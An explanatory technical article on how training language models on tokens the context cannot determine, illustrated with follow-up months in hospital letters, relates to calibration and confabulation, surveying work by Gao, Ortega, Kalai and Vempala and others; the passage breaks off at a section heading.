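# Training language models on targets the context cannot determine, and whether it teaches them to confabulate

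## What it means for a target to be undetermined, and what counts as confabulation

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing text, and no reader could work out everything it has to predict there. For example, the author of a page may have looked up a date, a document may break off before the passage that explains a name, or an answer may depend on a fact that never appeared in the model's training data. Language models are also known to produce false statements fluently and in detail. Training on targets that the available text cannot settle may teach them to present guesses as facts.

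### Next-token training

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step, the model uses the text so far, called the context, to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The target is the token that actually comes next in the training data. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among other tokens.

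Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the target more probable. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 for a target given probability 0.9, and about 4.6 for one given probability 0.01. The loss depends only on that probability, not on whether the target is true or whether the context offered any grounds for it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match the true distribution of what follows.

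To produce text, software uses those probabilities to choose a token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable. The software then adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the process. The text doesn't show the probabilities, so a reader who sees "March" can't tell whether the model gave it 0.99 or 0.08.

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge, general collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, usually questions with answers. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so both stages can include targets that the context cannot determine, unless developers mask those tokens (leave them out of the loss).

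### Three classes of target

For example, a hospital might train a model on several thousand letters to patients. In each example, the context is the patient's record followed by the letter up to its last line, which reads "Follow-up in" and then a month. A clerk took the month from an appointment book that the model never sees. All twelve months are equally common, and nothing in the record makes one more likely than another.

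Much of such a letter follows from the context. The drug names, for example, are in the record, and a careful reader could copy them out. Other details are undetermined targets, meaning that even a perfect reader with only the context would have to guess them. Suppose the letter mentions Canberra as the capital of Australia. The record contains no geography, but the fact appears in thousands of other documents, so a model can store it in its weights. This makes it a memorisable fact. The month of the follow-up visit is also undetermined, but the appointment appears nowhere else, so storing it would not help the model predict any other text.

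Many undetermined targets are harmless, and confabulation is a concern only for tokens that convey a fact. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Tokens* that next-token training counts "mom" as an error when the text has "mother", though that wrong guess produces no false statement. People also give different answers when asked for the next word of a passage, so *Predict the Next Word* (2024) compares models with the full distribution of human responses.

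A single training example cannot show whether its target is a memorisable fact or a one-off detail. A sentence about Canberra and one about Mrs Hale's appointment in March look alike to a model that has seen neither before, because each contains an association that nothing else in the data so far supports. Whether the association will be useful again depends on how often it recurs, and one occurrence is very little evidence of that.

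Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calculated how much a learner's error rises if it does not memorise rare examples. He counts a label as memorised if the learner gets it right after training on the example, but would probably get it wrong after training on the same data without that example. In his model, the data fall into many small groups, some rare but likely to appear again and others so rare that they almost never will. A learner that has seen only one example from a group cannot tell which kind of group it is, so it does better to memorise all such examples, including the useless ones, than to miss the useful ones. His numerical illustration has 50,000 groups with steeply falling frequencies and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate roughly seven percentage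 points above the best achievable.

Feldman's theorem is about labeling examples, so one should not infer too much from it about written text. It also concerns examples that are the only ones of their kind. By contrast, a model can learn from several thousand letters that "Follow-up in" is followed by each of the twelve months about equally often, though it could not learn this from any single letter.

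### Where undetermined targets come from

The simplest undetermined targets come from chance, such as a lottery number or the result of a coin toss. More often, somebody knew the answer, but the context does not include what that person knew.

Real hospital letters contain many details that a model's context does not support. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, examined 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. Two senior medical students compared each summary with the section of the clinical notes that a model would receive as its context. They marked 286 items that the section did not support or that conflicted with it, including 35 unsupported times. The doctors had mostly made no mistake, because they knew things that nobody had written down, that were recorded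 elsewhere in the file, or that had changed just before discharge. The count would probably be lower against the full file, and the two students often disagreed before agreeing on a final list. But the models in that study received only the one section, so they had no other source of support for these items.

Training documents also get cut, because developers commonly join them end to end and slice the result into pieces of equal length to use computing time efficiently. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, give the example of a report of an earthquake at 7 a.m. on a Monday. The cut falls after the report's opening, so the next piece contains only the end of the article and a summary with the words "Monday morning". The full article supports that phrase, but the piece the model trains on no longer includes the supporting text.

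Facts new to the model come up mainly in fine-tuning. The question of who won a provincial chess tournament, for example, has one right answer, but the question doesn't contain it, and if the pretraining text didn't either, the model has no way to know it.

Wrong labels are the last source. When an annotator slips at random, the resulting target doesn't follow from anything. But a mistake that many people share recurs, so a model can learn it as firmly as a fact.

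### Two kinds of uncertainty, relative to a context

The statistical terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" nearly fit these distinctions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili should give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

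Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, however, depends on what information the context supplies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping classes of data points that no rule can separate from one measurement of each point, but that can be separated cleanly once the learner receives a second. Similarly, if the context for a letter includes the relevant page of the appointment book, the model can copy the month from it. Given the record alone, uncertainty about the month is aleatoric, because no further learning from such letters would shrink it. If a model has not yet learned Australia's capital, its uncertainty about that fact is epistemic.

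Not everyone draws the line there. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, count seven schools of thought and show that some of them contradict each other on toy problems. For example, if a learner has narrowed a coin down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails, its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum when measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but close to a minimum when measured by how many remain.

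Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises an objection that applies directly to the letters. He constructs a case in which a hidden fact fully determines the answer, no amount of the usual training data reduces the uncertainty, and a single observation from another source removes it. He therefore proposes three categories, splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only a different source would reduce. If we treat the booked month as a hidden fact rather than a random draw, it belongs in the last category, because the appointment book would reveal it but a million more letters would not. The choice of name matters little for training, because either way the model's context does not contain the answer and more letters of the same sort will not supply it.

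In ordinary text, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are hard to tell apart. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one right continuation, and "Vänern is", which has many. The study had no access to true probabilities, so it used a larger model's predictions in their place. Where a small model's prediction was uncertain and the large model's was confident, the small model's uncertainty was treated as epistemic. Simple classifiers that read the small model's internal activations could predict which tokens these were, with an area under the curve above 0.9 (the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). A real weakness of the method is that it labels gaps in the larger model's knowledge as aleatoric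 uncertainty. Still, a model's internal state seems to carry some information about which kind of uncertainty is present.

### Confabulation and hallucination

"Hallucination" has come to mean almost any false output from a language model. Kalai and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Neither label indicates what caused the false output.

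Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use "confabulation" for a narrower class of errors in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). In their sense, a confabulation is a fluent claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes the answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes, on identical instructions, a wrong one. Their definition excludes three things that look similar from outside: errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

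Their test follows from the definition. They sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. When they asked a model what the protein STARD10 does, it linked the protein to cell movement in one sample and to the division of reproductive cells in another. Kalai and colleagues report a case even closer to the hospital letters. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

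A month the model makes up for a new letter fits the definition well. "Follow-up in March" is fluent, specific and probably false, and another sample could have given October. About one letter in twelve will have the right month by luck, and the definition does not count these as confabulation, although the model produced them in the same way. Greedy decoding returns the same month every time, so resampling does not reveal that the month is arbitrary, even though the model has no better basis for it.

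Varying answers do not prove that the context lacked the information, either. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" over ten attempts, even though the correct answer can be determined from the prompt. Showing that an undetermined target caused a confabulation requires examining the training data as well as the output.

### Three things called confidence

People call a model "confident" in at least three senses. They may mean the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to a word before that word is chosen. They may mean the certainty it states when asked, such as "90% sure". Or they may mean that it gives a plain answer, as opposed to abstention (declining, for example with "I don't know") or hedging (answering with a stated likelihood). These can disagree completely in the letters, where the model may give March a probability of one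 in twelve, write it without qualification, and reply "very sure" to a follow-up question.

Experiments show that the three are related but not interchangeable. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Low token probability in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Artificially strengthening the internal confidence signal in one model made it abstain less often. Stated confidence independently helped predict abstention, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

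Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined that last finding further. Four models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After he removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probability, the rest was still associated with the decision to show the answer, but its relation to correctness fell close to chance. On one set of factual questions, all four models scored between 54% and 65%, but their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 72%.

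Calibration is the agreement between a probability and the frequency of being right. In the definition that Guo and colleagues use, 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To measure it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares, within each bin, the average confidence with the share that proved correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

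ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.6. At the 0.9 level it gets 35 right, so its accuracy is 0.7 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. At the 0.6 level it gets 30 right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

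This calculation can use token probabilities or stated percentages, but a bare answer includes no number to check. A model can also have a low calibration error while knowing almost nothing about the answer. If the hospital's model gives every month a probability of one in twelve and draws one at random for each of 1,200 new letters, it will be right in about 100 of them. That share, 0.083, matches the confidence it assigned, so its calibration error is close to zero. The other 1,100 or so letters will state a definite appointment in the wrong month, and nothing in their wording will distinguish them from the correct ones.

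## What the training loss rewards when the answer is hidden

The hospital's model minimizes its training loss by giving each month a probability of one in twelve. Cross-entropy loss belongs to a family of penalties, first used to judge weather forecasts, under which a forecaster does best by reporting honest probabilities. But unlike someone reading a weather forecast, a patient receives only the name of a month, without its probability.

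### Why honest probabilities minimise the loss

A scoring rule grades a forecast by comparing the probabilities in it with what then happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they really hold. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The cross-entropy loss on one token, which forecasters call the logarithmic score, is strictly proper. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, set out, its expected value has two parts:

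expected loss = entropy of the true distribution + KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and no forecast can change it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the forecast matches the true distribution and positive otherwise.

Some natural-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the loss were one minus the probability of the target, and March were slightly more common than the other months. A model would then minimise its average loss by putting all its probability on March.

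All twelve months are equally common in the letters. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, in nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), for a model that assigns March different probabilities and splits the rest evenly over the other eleven months.

| Probability on March | Loss on a March letter | Loss on any other letter | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3.09 | 2.89 |
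| 0.90 | 0.11 | 4.70 | 4.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 7.00 | 6.42 |

The average loss in the first row is ln 12, the lowest possible. Raising the probability of one answer from one-twelfth to 90% lowers the loss by about 2.4 nats on one letter in twelve and raises it by about 2.2 nats on each of the other eleven.

Training reaches this optimum through many small corrections. The model computes a raw score for each token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Each training letter pushes the target's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the model gives March a probability of 0.9 and trains on twelve letters, one for each month. The March letter pushes March's score up by 0.1, and each of the other eleven pushes it down by 0.9. The net push is 9.8 downward, and it would be zero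 if March's probability were one-twelfth.

This assumes that the model learns the general pattern and does not memorise individual letters. If developers train on the same few thousand letters many times, the model may store each patient's month, and its training loss will fall below 2.48. It would then do worse on new patients than before, because what it stored about Mrs Hale does not apply to anyone else.

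### One month on the page

The loss scores the probabilities the model assigns to the twelve months, and ordinary training never samples a month from them. When the hospital uses the model, each letter states one month without qualification, and eleven in twelve letters are wrong. Greedy decoding has the same error rate because it gives every patient the same month, the one that training left with a slightly higher probability than the others.

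Meteorologists call a forecast like the model's twelve equal probabilities climatological. It uses only the historical record, such as the spread of past 4 July temperatures in Seattle, and ignores the current weather. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often not sharp, meaning they spread their probability widely. Publishing one does no harm, since readers can see how wide it is. Sampling from the model is more like picking a past year at random and announcing its temperature as tomorrow's.

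### The best prediction is an average over what is hidden

The same reasoning applies to any forecast made from partial information. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the only forecast with the best expected score is the distribution of the outcome given what the forecaster observed. The best forecast is therefore the same for two patients with identical records, even if their appointments differ.

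Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, calculate how much loss remains at this optimum. In their setting, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher that also sees a worked solution. Let z be the context the student sees, R the hidden information, and A the next token. For each value r of the hidden information, the teacher has a distribution q(A | z, r), but the student must use a single distribution p(A | z) for all of them. Minimising the average KL divergence between teacher and student gives:

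best p(A | z) = average of q(A | z, R) over the possible values of R

remaining divergence = I(A; R | z)

The second quantity is the conditional mutual information between the token and the hidden information. It measures how much less uncertain about A someone who already has z would be if they also learned R.

To prove this, we can write the average divergence as the sum of two terms. The first contains only the teacher's distributions, so the student can't affect it. The second is the cross-entropy between the averaged teacher distribution and the student's, which equals the entropy of the average plus the KL divergence between the average and the student. Only this KL divergence depends on the student, and it is zero only when the student matches the average. The loss is then the average divergence of the teacher's individual distributions from their mean, which is the mutual information.

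In the letters, R is the entry in the appointment book. Someone with the book would put all the probability on the booked month. Averaging this prediction over the possible entries gives each month a probability of one-twelfth and leaves a loss of ln 12, or about 2.48 nats. All of that loss comes from information that is in the book but not in the record.

Now suppose that in a second hospital the book fixes only the quarter of the year, and the clerk picks one of its three months at random. The best prediction from the record is still one-twelfth for each month, and the average loss is still 2.48. But even someone with the book would now have an average loss of ln 3, about 1.10, so the hidden entry accounts for only the remaining ln 4, about 1.39. The training loss and the trained model are the same for both hospitals, so cross-entropy training cannot distinguish a month that somebody knew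 from one that nobody could have known.

Hossain and colleagues also prove that the averaged distribution is at least as spread out as the teacher's distributions are on average. Copying a better-informed teacher should therefore make a model's probabilities less concentrated than the teacher's. This holds for the KL divergence in the direction given here, and reversing the direction changes the optimum. They caution that a capable enough student could recover some of a worked solution unaided, because the solution follows from the problem. Whether information is hidden therefore depends on what a learner can work out as well as on what it can see.

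### Gao's argument about copying a better-informed expert

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, drew a worrying conclusion from this kind of averaging. Behaviour cloning means training a model to maximise the probability of what human experts did in recorded demonstrations. Training on human text is the same procedure, with the writers as the experts. The trouble starts when the expert knew something that the recording leaves out. Gao's argument rests on an identity from elementary probability:

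P(x) = sum over h of P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the expert did or wrote, and h is a possible value of the hidden fact. The left side is the distribution a well-trained model samples from. The right side describes drawing a value of h according to how common it is, then writing what an expert would have written after observing that value. Both produce any given text with the same probability.

For the letters, the procedure is to roll a twelve-sided die, treat the result as the entry in the appointment book, and write the letter the clerk would have written. The clerk stated the month plainly because he or she had looked it up, and the model's letter states it just as plainly. The identity concerns only output, so it doesn't show that anything inside the model fixes a month before the word appears, though this makes no difference to the patient.

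Gao stresses that the output doesn't reveal the failure. Developers could in principle put everything the expert knew into the context, but so much is implicit in ordinary dealings between people that they are bound to miss something. A model trained on letters produces text of the same form whether or not the appointment book was in the context during training.

The argument also applies to asking questions. An expert with good common sense seldom needs to ask about everyday matters, so a model that copies the expert seldom asks either, even if it knows much less. Instead, it fills the gap by sampling from its probabilities. A model that knows more than the expert asks for information it doesn't need. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could mislead people about what the model can do.

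A model can learn to guess even when the context determines the answer. Gao imagines a task in which the expert can do sums mentally or use a calculator at a small penalty. An expert who is quick at arithmetic will rarely use the calculator. A model that copies the expert's habits but is worse at arithmetic will rarely use it either, so it will guess at sums it can't work out.

### When a guess becomes evidence

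When a model generates text, each word it draws becomes part of the context for the next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what follows from this using a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

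1. The model has to choose a box. The expert opened each equally often, so the model gives each a probability of one half and draws, say, box 1.
2. The model has to predict what is inside. In every recording the opened box held the prize, so the model gives the prize a probability of 1. The true chance is one half.

In the recordings, the expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, but the model's own choice is not, even though it looks the same in the context. In the notation of causal inference, the model computes P(prize | box 1), the probability given that we observed the chooser pick box 1. It should compute P(prize | do(box 1)), the probability given that the chooser picked box 1 without knowing where the prize was.

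The letters could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the clerk reserves January for patients with an abnormal biopsy, one patient in twelve, and the context leaves out the biopsy result. In the training letters, a sentence about the abnormal result always follows a January appointment. A model that samples January will then write, with probability close to 1, that the biopsy was abnormal, even though the chance that this patient's biopsy was abnormal is still one in twelve.

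Training makes the model's probabilities calibrated for text that people wrote, where a January appointment really did reflect a biopsy. But when the model continues its own text, it can give a later sentence a probability close to 1 even though the claim in it is probably false. Checking only that sentence's token probabilities would not reveal the uncertainty. Generating the letter from the start many times would, because only about one version in twelve would mention an abnormal biopsy.

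Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling task with five options, using an expert who picked the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past choices as the expert's tended to repeat them. In one of the three runs shown in the paper, it picked the same inferior option in 19 of 20 rounds. Imitators that took only the payoffs as evidence, not their own choices, explored more and found the best option. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem that robotics researchers call the "latching effect", in which a learner that lacks the expert's information repeats its last action.

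*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model answering a question about a research paper whose author it can't identify. The model writes "Maxwell" at random, and its later sentences treat Maxwell as the author. An experiment on chat models is at least consistent with this. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation to support it. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models evidently had information against many of these claims but still made them after committing to an answer. The result doesn't show that hidden information in the training text caused this, since chat models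 also go through training that rewards helpful-sounding explanations.

More text of the same kind would not fix the problem, because its authors would have the same hidden knowledge. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own output to the training data would only confirm its errors. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes these errors in the limit, and they show improvement in small games. The two results are compatible because Douglas and colleagues' retraining data includes what actually happened after each action. Similarly, January letters written by the model would help if they came with the true biopsy results but do harm if they came with results the model invented. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the context already reveals most of what the author knew.

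### Confident wording with honest probabilities

Gao's title is too strong if "miscalibrated" refers to token probabilities. He writes that the behaviour-cloning objective does not encourage calibration, but cross-entropy does encourage calibrated token probabilities, as the arithmetic of the letters shows. It does not encourage the model to express uncertainty in the text. His argument therefore implies that the model will sample answers from calibrated probabilities and state them without hedging.

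Proper scoring rules guarantee calibrated probabilities only at the optimum, which no real model reaches. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model is still close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its predictions would lower the loss by much. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 70% and is right 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities to 60% would reduce the loss, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement.

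Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested this on whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning as Farquhar and colleagues did, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They then checked how often that group's answer was right. Across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, nearly all the models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Less accurate models were about as well calibrated as more accurate ones.

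They also compared a pretrained model with a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers (behaviour cloning) and a version then trained further on which of two answers people preferred. The imitating model stayed better calibrated than the one trained on preferences, which was badly calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it counts against the idea that imitation itself distorts the probabilities. It also gives some reason to doubt Gao's hope that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its output, would restore calibration. He assumed that overconfidence would lower the reward, but a reward for answers that people like may not penalise it.

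Nakkiran and colleagues expect this mechanism to produce calibration only where a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. On mathematics problems, pretrained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

### Doubt at the authors' rate

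A model can learn to write "I don't know" like any other phrase, with its frequency set by the loss. Suppose the book is blank for 30% of patients, and the clerk ends those patients' letters with "month not recorded". If the patients' records don't show which ones these are, the best prediction gives that phrase a probability of 0.30 and each month about 0.058.

Sampled letters will contain the phrase 30% of the time and name a month the other 70%, although the model cannot determine the month from the context for any patient. The phrase is as likely to appear for a patient with a booked month as for one without. A model that used the phrase more often would have a higher loss, because 70% of the training letters name a month. Giving the phrase a probability of 0.9, for example, raises the average loss from 2.35 nats to 3.38.

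With greedy decoding, the result depends on an incidental detail of wording. If "month not recorded" and the twelve month names are alternatives at the same point in the sentence, "month not recorded" is the most probable continuation, and the model writes it in every letter. If the wordings diverge one word earlier, with "Follow-up in" at 70% and "Follow-up month not recorded" at 30%, the model names a month in every letter.

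The rate can vary with the context. If most of the blanks come from one ward and the record names the ward, the model will learn to use the phrase mainly there. Similarly, people may hedge more about obscure subjects, and a model that imitates them would then hedge more where it is also likely to know less. But an author who has just looked up an obscure date states it without hedging, and training rewards the model for doing the same.

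Some observations of real models fit this account. Zhou (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 expressions such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" to questions and found that expressions of high certainty lowered accuracy by 7% compared with those of low certainty. On question-and-answer websites in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in the answers and expressions of certainty in the questions. Zhou suggests that models may be copying this usage rather than expressing their own uncertainty.

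*Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study, measured how often chat models from 2023 expressed any degree of confidence. They did so in only 5% of answers to a plain prompt, 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 65% when it explicitly asked for expressions of confidence. Those models had gone through more than imitation training, so the low starting rate can't be attributed to imitation alone. Still, changing the prompt raised the rate without giving the models any new facts about the questions.

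## Proofs that a well-fitted model must sometimes state falsehoods

A model that imitates better-informed authors states its guesses as plainly as they state facts they looked up. How often those guesses are false depends on how much the training data leaves out. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, for one kind of fact, a model whose probabilities fit its training text well must generate falsehoods at least roughly as often as further text from the same source would mention facts missing from the training data.

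### Facts that follow no pattern

The theorem concerns facts that nobody could infer from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Most made-up sentences of that form would be false. By contrast, a model can learn the rule behind inequalities such as 572 < 120523, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong.

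Kalai and Vempala make the conditions as favourable as they can. In their setting, every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the documents are a random sample from a fixed source, and the model generates text without a prompt. They also assume that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors.

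To estimate how much the data has missed, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training data contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about three people who are not famous. Each of the ten was equally likely to come last, and the last statement would have concerned someone new only if it was about one of the three people mentioned once. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore that 30% of further statements will concern someone the data has not mentioned. This estimate is very rough with only ten statements, but the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

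The three obscure birthdays are in the training data, so the model can memorise them. They matter to the theorem only because they indicate how many other people are missing from the data.

With n training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

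The third term is negligible for lunches, because there are vastly more lunches that a person did not eat than lunches they did. But each person has only 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, which makes the term 300/364, or 0.82. The bound is then useless unless more than 82% of the facts appear only once.

### From generating statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues found a tighter bound with a different argument, which also covers prompts and answers such as "I don't know". They start by observing that any model that generates statements can also be used to classify them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as false otherwise.

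To test the judge, one draws half the test statements from the source of the training data, which contains only true statements, and half at random from all plausible falsehoods. The threshold is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Without prompts, the main inequality is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
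- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the source's text that does.

Suppose the source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training data covers 800 of them. The model memorises those 800 and gives them 80% of its probability. It spreads the other 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the remaining 200 people. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each statement about an unseen person has a probability of 1/365,000, which is below the threshold, so the judge classifies them all as false, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up a tenth of the test, and the judge makes no other mistakes, so err_iiv is 0.1. Statements above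 the threshold make up 80% of both the model's output and the source's text, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 1/364, or about 0.197. The model's error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately.

1. The judge may accept a false statement. The test includes each false statement with a probability of 1/(2|E|), but the model generates this one with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
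2. The judge may reject a true statement. If a share T of the source's text lies below the threshold, these mistakes add T/2 to err_iiv. At least T − δ of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. No more than |V|/|E| of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least T − δ − |V|/|E|, is false.

Adding the two parts gives the inequality, which also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, cannot use a pronoun earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". A version of the theorem for multiple-choice questions implies that the model gets at least half of such cases wrong.

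### Birthdays that the data never mentions

To apply the inequality to arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of the answers to other questions. They also assume that the people who wrote the training text give that answer with some probability and otherwise write "I don't know".

The training data contains no information about the birthdays of people it never mentions, so we can treat those birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. By then the judge's verdicts are fixed, and every date is equally likely to be right. Whatever its verdicts, the judge therefore gets half the test statements about these people wrong on average. Twice its error rate is then about equal to the share of statements that concern unseen people, which the Good-Turing method estimates.

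Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the data contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are singletons. If δ is zero, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, so at least 18% of the model's birthday statements will be false. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term rises to 0.118 and the bound drops to about 8%.

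The theorem can't be made much stronger. Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses evenly on the rest, and has a δ of zero. With 100 million statements, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, with the same 99% probability.

The hospital letters are an extreme case because each patient's appointment appears in only one letter, so the singleton rate is 1. Like the hospital's model, the memorise-and-guess procedure names the wrong month for eleven in twelve new patients. If the clerk writes "month not recorded" in 30% of letters, the singleton rate falls to 0.7 and the procedure is wrong in about 64% of letters. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore reject the idea that removing errors from the training data and adding admissions of ignorance would solve most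 of the problem.

### Missing facts and harmful targets

The singleton rate doesn't show that training on one-off facts teaches a model to make things up. The theorem concerns errors about people who are absent from the data, and its lower bound applies to any training procedure, including one that leaves every singleton out of the loss. Such a procedure could change δ, but the theorem doesn't predict in which direction. If developers deleted the singletons from the data, the remaining data would no longer be a random sample and the theorem would not apply. Finding out whether these targets do harm requires training models with and without them.

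The framework also leaves out some undetermined targets. Kalai and colleagues assume that the prompt and response together determine whether the response is an error. If two patients had identical records but different appointments, the same letter would be right for one and wrong for the other. They call such missing information "hidden context", connect it with aleatoric uncertainty, and leave it to future work.

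These bounds also don't explain every common kind of falsehood. The title of a book or article usually appears many times in training data, in citations, catalogues and its authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason that a model must invent references. They suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

### What a model gives up to escape the bound

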